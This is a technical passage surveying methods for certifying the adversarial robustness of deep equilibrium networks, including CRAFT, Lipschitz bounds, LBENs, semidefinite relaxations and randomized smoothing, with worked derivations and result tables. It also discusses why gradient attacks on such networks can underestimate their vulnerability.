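Certifying robustness around single images leaves most of the input space unchecked. If a network has few inputs, the whole space can be divided into small boxes and each one certified. Müller and colleagues did this for a collision-avoidance system that advises a pilot to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or reports that no turn is needed. Its inputs are the relative position and heading of another aircraft. They trained a monDEQ with 100 neurons to reproduce a large table of recommended actions.

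CRAFT proved that the recommendation is constant on boxes that together cover 82.8% of the relevant input region. Most of the rest lay along the boundaries between recommendations, where a box that straddles a boundary cannot be certified. In one slice of the input space, an area certified as "strong right" surrounded a small uncertified pocket that sampling could easily have missed. The certificates prove what the network recommends, but whether that recommendation is safe depends on the table.

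### Removing one part at a time

To see which parts of CRAFT matter, Müller and colleagues changed them one at a time on the 87-neuron network at ε = 0.05.

| Version | Enclosing set found | Certified | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CRAFT | 100 | 30 | 17.48 |
| Plain box, no zonotope | 100 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Zonotope without the added box | 100 | 30 | 23.18 |
| Peaceman-Rachford only | 100 | 27 | 4.10 |
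| Forward-backward only | 100 | 26 | 7.99 |
| No tuning of the ReLU slopes | 100 | 24 | 7.81 |
| No tightening after containment | 100 | 0 | 7.14 |
| No enlargement | 50 | 9 | 18.89 |

The plain box converged on all 100 images and certified none, although at least 30 of them were robust. This is the two-neuron example on a realistic scale. A good choice of solver made the box converge on a monDEQ trained without bounds, but the box was still too wide to prove anything. (With forward-backward splitting, the box diverged on the sample image that Müller and colleagues plotted.)

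Without the tightening stage, CRAFT also certified nothing. A set can pass the containment test only while it is still loose, so the set used to prove that the equilibria are enclosed can rarely be used to prove the classification as well. The preservation theorem lets CRAFT use a different set for each proof.

The added box did not affect how many images CRAFT certified here, but without it the solver settings had to be chosen much more carefully. Without the box, Müller and colleagues found no value of α that worked for forward-backward splitting on this network.

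The parallel lines around an undecided ReLU can have any slope between 0 and 1. For images already close to being certified, CRAFT unrolls 40 solver steps and tunes the slopes by gradient descent, much as Prover tunes its planes. This certified six more images.

CRAFT is not guaranteed to find an enclosing set. The exact iteration converges, but the errors from ReLU and from reducing the columns could make the computed sets diverge, or the test could miss a containment that holds. Müller and colleagues always found an enclosing set in their experiments with Peaceman-Rachford splitting and enlargement.

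### Work since 2023

No later deterministic verifier appears to have surpassed CRAFT on general monDEQs. Chen's web page for the SemiSDP paper lists CRAFT as the state of the art. Related work has moved to other fixed-point problems and other guarantees.

Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Uncertain Data*, apply zonotopes to training instead of inference. Their system, ZORRO, encloses all the linear models that gradient descent could produce from a dataset with missing or erroneous entries. Each training step multiplies uncertain data by uncertain parameters, so the exact expressions become polynomials that grow exponentially. ZORRO replaces them with linear expressions and reduces the number of segments in the zonotope.

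In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, the zonotopes diverged with an ordinary reduction even though a bounded set contained all the optimal models. They therefore designed a reduction that keeps the error variables from the data separate from those that the approximations introduce. For ridge regression, which penalises large parameters, they prove that a fixed zonotope exists with this reduction and derive a formula for it. ZORRO thus has the convergence guarantee that CRAFT lacks and doesn't need a containment test to find the fixed set, but it applies only to linear models.

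*Certified Inference and Training for Deep Equilibrium Networks* addresses the difference between the exact equilibrium and the computed one. Its algorithm follows an equilibrium from a known starting point as the input changes and includes rounding in its error bounds. It reports either certified success or an inconclusive result. It also handles networks with several equilibria by specifying which one to follow. CRAFT's containment theorem does not extend to these networks because it requires the solver to have only one possible limit. The two methods could be used together on a monDEQ, with CRAFT bounding the exact equilibria for a whole box of inputs and the newer algorithm bounding the numerical error for one input at a time.

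Scale remains the main obstacle. The largest equilibrium layer in CRAFT's experiments had 800 neurons, and the time for a containment test grows with the cube of the number of neurons. In *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Serialized Random Smoothing*, Gao, Hou and colleagues say that deterministic methods such as interval and Lipschitz bounds cannot certify equilibrium models on large datasets, and they use probabilistic guarantees instead.

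## Certificates from Lipschitz bounds, semidefinite programs and random smoothing

Some certificates for equilibrium networks use only the weights, treat the equilibrium equation as a constraint in an optimisation problem, or count the network's predictions on noisy copies of an input. None of them propagates a set of states through the solver. Most limit the perturbation in the Euclidean norm (ℓ2), whereas a box limits it in the maximum norm (ℓ∞), so results must be converted before comparison.

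### How far an equilibrium can move

For a monDEQ, the monotone-operator condition limits how far the equilibrium moves when the input changes. Suppose that two inputs differ by Δ and their equilibria by d. The arguments of the activations then differ by v = Wd + UΔ. As in the uniqueness proof, dᵢ = θᵢvᵢ with θᵢ between 0 and 1, so d·v ≥ ‖d‖². Substituting for v gives

d·(I − W)d ≤ d·UΔ

The left side is at least m‖d‖², and the right side is at most ‖d‖‖U‖‖Δ‖. Therefore

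‖d‖ ≤ (‖U‖/m) ‖Δ‖

Pabbaraju, Winston and Kolter first proved this bound in *Estimating Lipschitz Constants of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models* (2021), by following the steps of a splitting solver. The bound does not depend on depth, whereas Lipschitz bounds for feedforward networks get much weaker as depth increases.

To turn the bound into a certificate, let the scores be y = Cz + e and let i be the correct class. The difference yᵢ − yⱼ changes by at most ‖Cᵢ − Cⱼ‖‖U‖/m per unit of Euclidean distance, so the answer cannot change within the radius

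R = min over j of (yᵢ − yⱼ) m / (‖Cᵢ − Cⱼ‖‖U‖)

Once ‖U‖ and the norms ‖Cᵢ − Cⱼ‖ are known, each image takes one forward pass.

This certifies the small example of Müller and colleagues on which even the tightest box failed. In the form with strong self-inhibition, m is 5 and ‖U‖ is √2, so the equilibrium moves by at most 0.283 per unit of input (the exact figure is 0.277). The margin z₁ − z₂ is 0.0385 at the input (0.2, 0.5), which gives R ≈ 0.096. Each coordinate can move by 0.05, so the corners of the input box are 0.071 from that input. The ball of radius R therefore contains the whole box, and the network assigns class 1 throughout the box.

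### From balls to boxes in image dimensions

In n dimensions, the corners of a box with half-width ε are √n ε from its centre, so a Euclidean certificate must have at least that radius to cover the box. The factor √n is 1.4 in the two-neuron example, 28 for MNIST (784 pixels), 55 for CIFAR-10 (3,072 values) and 388 for an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours.

On CIFAR-10, researchers often report certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 36/255. A certificate at this radius guarantees robustness in a box of half-width 0.65/255, which is less than one step of pixel brightness. The usual boxes, with half-widths of 2/255 and 8/255, require Euclidean radii of 0.43 and 1.74.

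Chen and colleagues report Lipschitz constants for a trained 87-neuron monDEQ on MNIST in *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification*. The bound of Pabbaraju and colleagues, multiplied by ‖C‖, gives a constant of 4.80 for the scores in the Euclidean norm. This becomes 824 when converted to the maximum norm. A factor of 28 comes from the input dimension, and the remaining factor of about 6 comes from measuring C by its row sums. The second factor is avoidable because no single score changes by more than the Euclidean length of the change in all the scores, so 4.80 × 28 ≈ 134 is also a valid constant.

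Chen and colleagues also conclude that monDEQs are much more robust to ℓ2 perturbations than to ℓ∞ ones. At ε = 0.1, ℓ2 attacks failed on 99 of 100 images, while ℓ∞ attacks failed on only 15. However, the ℓ∞ box reaches 28 times as far as the ℓ2 ball at the same ε, so the comparison mostly reflects the difference in size.

### Lipschitz-bounded equilibrium networks

Pabbaraju and colleagues bound U, C and the feedback separately, which can overestimate their combined effect. Revay and colleagues bound them together. Let γ be the Lipschitz constant that one wants for the scores. Their condition requires a diagonal matrix Λ with positive entries such that

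2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ − (CᵀC + ΛUUᵀΛ)/γ

has only positive eigenvalues. To see why this suffices, weight the earlier inequality by Λ:

2d·Λ(I − W)d ≤ 2d·ΛUΔ

The condition implies that the left side is at least (‖Cd‖² + ‖UᵀΛd‖²)/γ. The right side is at most ‖UᵀΛd‖²/γ + γ‖Δ‖², because 2ab ≤ a²/γ + γb² for any numbers a and b. The UᵀΛd terms cancel, leaving ‖Cd‖ ≤ γ‖Δ‖.

A Lipschitz-bounded equilibrium network (LBEN) satisfies the condition by construction. One trains U, C, Λ and two further matrices V and S freely, and computes

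W = I − Λ⁻¹((CᵀC + ΛUUᵀΛ)/(2γ) + VᵀV + δI + S − Sᵀ)

with a small δ > 0. Larger input or output weights automatically produce more self-inhibition in W, which keeps the constant at γ. An epoch took 14.8 seconds, compared with 14.4 for a monDEQ. An earlier method that imposed a similar constraint on feedforward networks made training almost 50 times slower.

Revay and colleagues trained networks on MNIST and searched for pairs of inputs that the network maps as far apart as possible. The table also shows the error under an attack that takes one gradient step of Euclidean length up to 5.

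| Network | Clean error | Error under attack | Guaranteed constant | Largest observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted equilibrium network | 2.08% | 48.75% | none | 239 |
| monDEQ | 2.04% | 55.8% | not given | 7.75 |
| LBEN, γ = 5 | 1.81% | 46.4% | 5 | 2.91 |
| LBEN, γ = 1 | 2.36% | 19.4% | 1 | 0.865 |
| LBEN, γ = 0.2 | 7.41% | 14.4% | 0.2 | 0.184 |

For γ of 1 or less, the observed constant is at least 86% of the guaranteed one, so the bound is nearly tight. The certificate for a particular image can still be loose, because the constant describes the most sensitive region of the input space and the image may lie where the network's output changes much more slowly. The unrestricted network withstood this attack better than the monDEQ, even though its observed constant was 30 times as large.

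### Starting from a feedforward network

*Exploiting Connections between Lipschitz Structures for Certifiably Robust Deep Equilibrium Models* (Havens, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) shows that many networks with a known Lipschitz constant can be written as LBENs. Revay and colleagues had noted that every monDEQ is an LBEN for some sufficiently large γ, but that this γ could be far above ‖U‖/m, making the certificates too weak to be useful.

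With C = I, γ = ‖U‖/m and Λ = I/‖U‖, the condition's matrix has no negative eigenvalues but may have a zero eigenvalue. A zero eigenvalue is acceptable because a monDEQ is already known to have a unique solution, so the monDEQ keeps its original constant when rewritten as an LBEN. Havens and colleagues give similar formulas for several feedforward designs.

One can therefore train such a network, rewrite it as an LBEN and continue training without losing the guarantee. On MNIST, Havens and colleagues started from a monDEQ with Lipschitz constant 1. Forty epochs of fine-tuning raised its clean accuracy from 88.6% to 92.7% and its certified accuracy at Euclidean radius 1 from 63.4% to 73.1%. For colour images they started from SLL, a residual feedforward network with constant 1. The table gives certified accuracy by Euclidean radius.

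| Data and network | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SLL | 65.4% | 55.5% | 45.8% | 36.3% | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-10, LBEN from random weights | 45.1% | 36.1% | 27.7% | 20.7% | 4.3% |
| CIFAR-10, LBEN from SLL | 65.5% | 56.2% | 47.2% | 38.0% | 12.3% |
| CIFAR-100, SLL | 39.8% | 28.8% | 20.7% | 14.9% | 3.8% |
| CIFAR-100, LBEN from random weights | 29.2% | 17.6% | 11.7% | 7.8% | 1.5% |
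| CIFAR-100, LBEN from SLL | 40.3% | 29.1% | 20.9% | 15.3% | 4.1% |

Nearly all of the accuracy comes from the feedforward network. The equilibrium form adds at most 1.7 points on CIFAR-10, and some of that gain may come from the 40 extra epochs, since the table has no SLL network trained for as long. The approach also scales badly for convolutions because the conversion involves inverses and square roots, which turn a 3 × 3 kernel into one as large as the image. Havens and colleagues did not try Tiny ImageNet for this reason.

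Interval methods certified higher accuracy than these Euclidean results when both are compared in the maximum norm. The 38.0% certified at Euclidean radius 108/255 also holds for boxes of half-width 1.95/255. At 2/255, the IBP-trained feedforward network of Melis and colleagues reached 65.08%. For boxes of half-width 8/255, the LBEN would need a Euclidean radius of 1.74, so it cannot certify more than the 12.3% it reaches at radius 1, while CerDEQ certified 35.0%. The networks differ in size and training, but a gap this wide is to be expected when a certificate has to cover a ball that lies mostly outside the box.

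The multiscale equilibrium models that do best on images use group normalisation, which can have a large Lipschitz constant because it divides by a standard deviation that can be close to zero. *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* bounds this constant by the learned scale divided by √ε, where ε is a small safety constant. With ε = 10⁻⁵, the bound is about 316 times the scale. The redesigned model only subtracts the mean, and it limits the norms of the convolutions. These changes are meant to make the solver converge, so they constrain how the update responds to the state rather than to the image. If the update contracts by a factor q in the state and changes by at most κ per unit of input, the equilibrium moves by at most κ/(1 − q) per unit of input, so one could also derive certificates from this design.

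### The equilibrium as a set of polynomial constraints

Chen and colleagues' verifier, SemiSDP, describes the equilibrium without a solver. The equation z = ReLU(v) holds exactly when

z(z − v) = 0, z ≥ v and z ≥ 0

Writing this for every neuron, with v = Wz + Ux + b, turns the equilibrium equation into constraints of degree at most two. The input box adds the quadratic constraint (xᵢ − x₀ᵢ)² ≤ ε² for each pixel. For each wrong class j, the method maximises yⱼ − yᵢ over all x and z that satisfy these constraints. If every maximum is negative, the image is certifiably robust.

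This problem is not convex and is hard to solve exactly. The standard relaxation, due to Shor, stacks the number 1, all the inputs and all the neurons into one vector p, and replaces p with the matrix P = ppᵀ, which contains every product of two entries. Each quadratic constraint is linear in P, so the only nonconvex constraint left is that P has the form ppᵀ. The relaxation replaces this constraint with a weaker one, that P is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, which makes the problem a semidefinite program. Relaxing a constraint cannot lower the maximum, so a negative maximum in the relaxed problem proves that the original maximum is also negative.

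For a single undecided ReLU whose input lies between −a and a, the relaxation allows exactly the same triangle as linear methods. It is more precise than they are on whole networks because P also contains products of different neurons' values, which reflect how those values vary together.

Chen and colleagues also used semidefinite programs to compute a Lipschitz constant valid for all test images and, for each image, a small ellipsoid that contains all possible scores. The table shows how many of the first 100 MNIST test images each certificate covered on the 87-neuron network.

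| Certificate | ℓ2, 0.1 | ℓ∞, 0.01 | ℓ∞, 0.05 | ℓ∞, 0.1 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz, from ‖U‖/m | 91 | 0 | 0 | 0 | negligible |
| Lipschitz, semidefinite | 91 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1,500 s in total |
| Ellipsoid | 99 | 92 | 0 | 0 | 500 s per image |
| Score differences | 99 | 99 | 24 | 0 | 1,350 s per image |
| Withstood attack | 99 | 99 | 82 | 15 | |

The semidefinite Lipschitz constant for the maximum norm is 109, far below 824 but only about a fifth below the 134 that a more careful conversion gives. Bounding the score differences directly works much better, because it uses the activations possible near each image. CRAFT still certified a few more images at ε = 0.05.

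The method stopped at 87 neurons mainly because of computing time. For score differences, P has 1 + 784 + 87 = 872 rows, well below the 5,000 that Chen and colleagues give as their solver's limit. But each program took about 150 seconds on a laptop, and an image needs up to nine of them. On CIFAR-10, the inputs would take up 3,072 rows. In the program for the Lipschitz constant they would take up twice as many, which alone exceeds the limit.

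Semidefinite programming is still a leading method for bounding the Lipschitz constants of feedforward networks, according to *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026). One recent verifier, ECLipsE, avoids a single large matrix by splitting the constraint by layer. An equilibrium layer in which every neuron feeds every other cannot be split this way. Chen and colleagues mention a faster first-order solver for feedforward networks, but adapting it to equilibrium layers would require solving a fixed-point equation for every gradient.

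### A vote over noisy copies

Random smoothing treats the network as a black box. It replaces the classifier with a smoothed one that returns the class the original network predicts most often under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel.

Suppose the winning class has probability p under this noise. Moving the image by a Euclidean distance s can lower the probability at worst to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The worst case occurs when a flat boundary separates the winning class from the rest and the image moves straight towards it. The probability stays above one half, and the class keeps winning, as long as s is below

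R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Since p is unknown, one samples many noisy copies, typically 10,000, counts the votes and uses a lower confidence bound on p. The certificate can therefore be wrong, with a probability of at most 0.001 per image in the experiments below. It applies only to the smoothed classifier, so anyone who wants the guarantee must deploy that classifier instead of the original network. Each answer then requires classifying many noisy copies.

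Gao and colleagues were the first to apply random smoothing to equilibrium networks. With a standard solver, certifying one CIFAR-10 image took 12.9 seconds on a data-centre GPU and one ImageNet image took 88.3 seconds, because the solver has to find a separate equilibrium for each noisy copy of the image.

### Reusing the previous equilibrium

The noisy copies of an image resemble one another, and so do their equilibria. Serialized random smoothing therefore starts the solver for each batch of copies from the solutions for the previous batch instead of from zero. The first batch needs the full number of steps, but one to three are enough for each later batch.

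Stopping so early makes each answer depend on the one before. If the solver took no steps, every vote would repeat the first, and 10,000 votes would contain no more information than one. The usual confidence bound would be invalid because it assumes independent votes.

Gao and colleagues correct for this as follows:

1. Set aside a small random sample of the noisy copies, with the answers that the shortened solver gave.
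2. Solve these again from zero with the full number of steps.
3. Among the copies that voted for the winning class, count how many the full solver assigns to another class, and compute an upper confidence bound on the share of such false votes.
4. Remove this share from the winning class's total and compute R from the votes that remain.

With high probability, the remaining votes are no more than the full solver would have given on the same noise, which is independent from copy to copy. Each of the two confidence bounds gets half of the allowed error probability. For example, if the winning class has 9,000 of 10,000 votes and up to 5% of those 9,000 may be false, 450 votes are removed. With σ = 0.5, this lowers the certified radius from about 0.61 to 0.50.

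The table shows certified accuracy by Euclidean radius, with σ = 0.5 for the larger of two CIFAR-10 models and σ = 1 for ImageNet.

| Data and method | Steps | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 30 | 67% | 45% | 23% | 12% | 12.89 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 1 | 28% | 13% | 5% | 1% | 1.06 |
| CIFAR-10, serialized | 1 | 63% | 45% | 22% | 12% | 1.79 |
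| CIFAR-10, serialized | 3 | 66% | 45% | 23% | 11% | 2.55 |
| ImageNet, standard | 14 | 45% | 39% | 33% | 28% | 88.33 |
| ImageNet, serialized | 1 | 40% | 34% | 32% | 27% | 15.21 |
| ImageNet, serialized | 3 | 44% | 39% | 33% | 28% | 27.48 |

With three steps, the certificates are almost as good as the standard ones and take a fifth of the time to compute on CIFAR-10 and a third on ImageNet. The sevenfold speed-up in the paper's abstract is for the one-step version on CIFAR-10, which loses up to four points. A single step from zero does far worse, so the one-step version's performance comes mostly from reusing solutions.

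On CIFAR-10, at the four radii used by Havens and colleagues, Gao and colleagues report certified accuracies of 59%, 53%, 48% and 22% for the one-step version. The LBEN started from SLL reached 56.2%, 47.2%, 38.0% and 12.3%. Smoothing does clearly better, though its guarantee is of a weaker kind. It does not help with large boxes either. Even if all 10,000 votes agree, R is only about 1.6 at σ = 0.5, and a box of 8/255 requires 1.74.

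Little of this depends on the network being an equilibrium model. A feedforward ResNet-110, trained and tested the same way, certified 41% at radius 0.5 and 23% at radius 1, compared with 45% and 23% for the equilibrium model with the standard solver. No later equilibrium network appears to have improved on these Euclidean results.

### Attacks that follow the wrong gradient

Accuracy under attack is a useful upper bound on certified accuracy only if the attack is strong. For equilibrium networks, the standard attacks can be very weak. They compute the gradient by differentiating z = f(z, x), which gives a formula containing (I − J)⁻¹. If the solver stops before it reaches an equilibrium, that equation does not hold, and the gradient can point in a direction that does not help the attack.

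In *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, Yang, Pang and Liu (2022) found an extreme case on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. They trained an equilibrium network on attacked images, allowing the solver only eight steps. The solver stopped so far from convergence that one more update still changed the state by over 75% of its length. The network classified 78.24% of clean images correctly. Projected gradient descent with the supposedly exact gradient raised accuracy slightly, to 79.97%, and using 1,000 attack steps instead of ten changed almost nothing. When the attack differentiated through a few explicit solver steps instead, accuracy fell to 37.07%. Square, an attack that queries the network without using gradients, reduced it to 5.95%.

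Convergence did not remove the problem entirely. Yang and colleagues also trained a network with 50 solver steps and, as a defence, read its answer from an intermediate state. Its accuracy was 75.25% under the standard attack, which targets the final state, but 12.44% when they attacked intermediate states.

Yang and colleagues then took the strongest attack against each defence and compared their best networks with feedforward ones of similar size. An equilibrium network with 10 million parameters kept 47.12% accuracy under projected gradient descent and 48.37% under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, while ResNet-18 kept 53.58% and 48.51%. With 48 million parameters, the equilibrium network kept 51.70% and 54.09%, and a wide ResNet kept 56.60% and 52.19%. They describe the equilibrium networks as competitive or slightly better. But AutoAttack, normally the stronger test, was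 the weaker one against the equilibrium networks. Judged by the lower figure for each network, both equilibrium networks are slightly behind.

Such an overestimate makes certificates look looser than they are, since some images that withstood the attack are not robust. The risk is smaller for monDEQs and CerDEQ, whose solvers provably converge if run long enough. *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* presents a solver that allows exact gradients to be computed. The method is meant for training, but an attacker could use the same gradients to avoid the overestimate.
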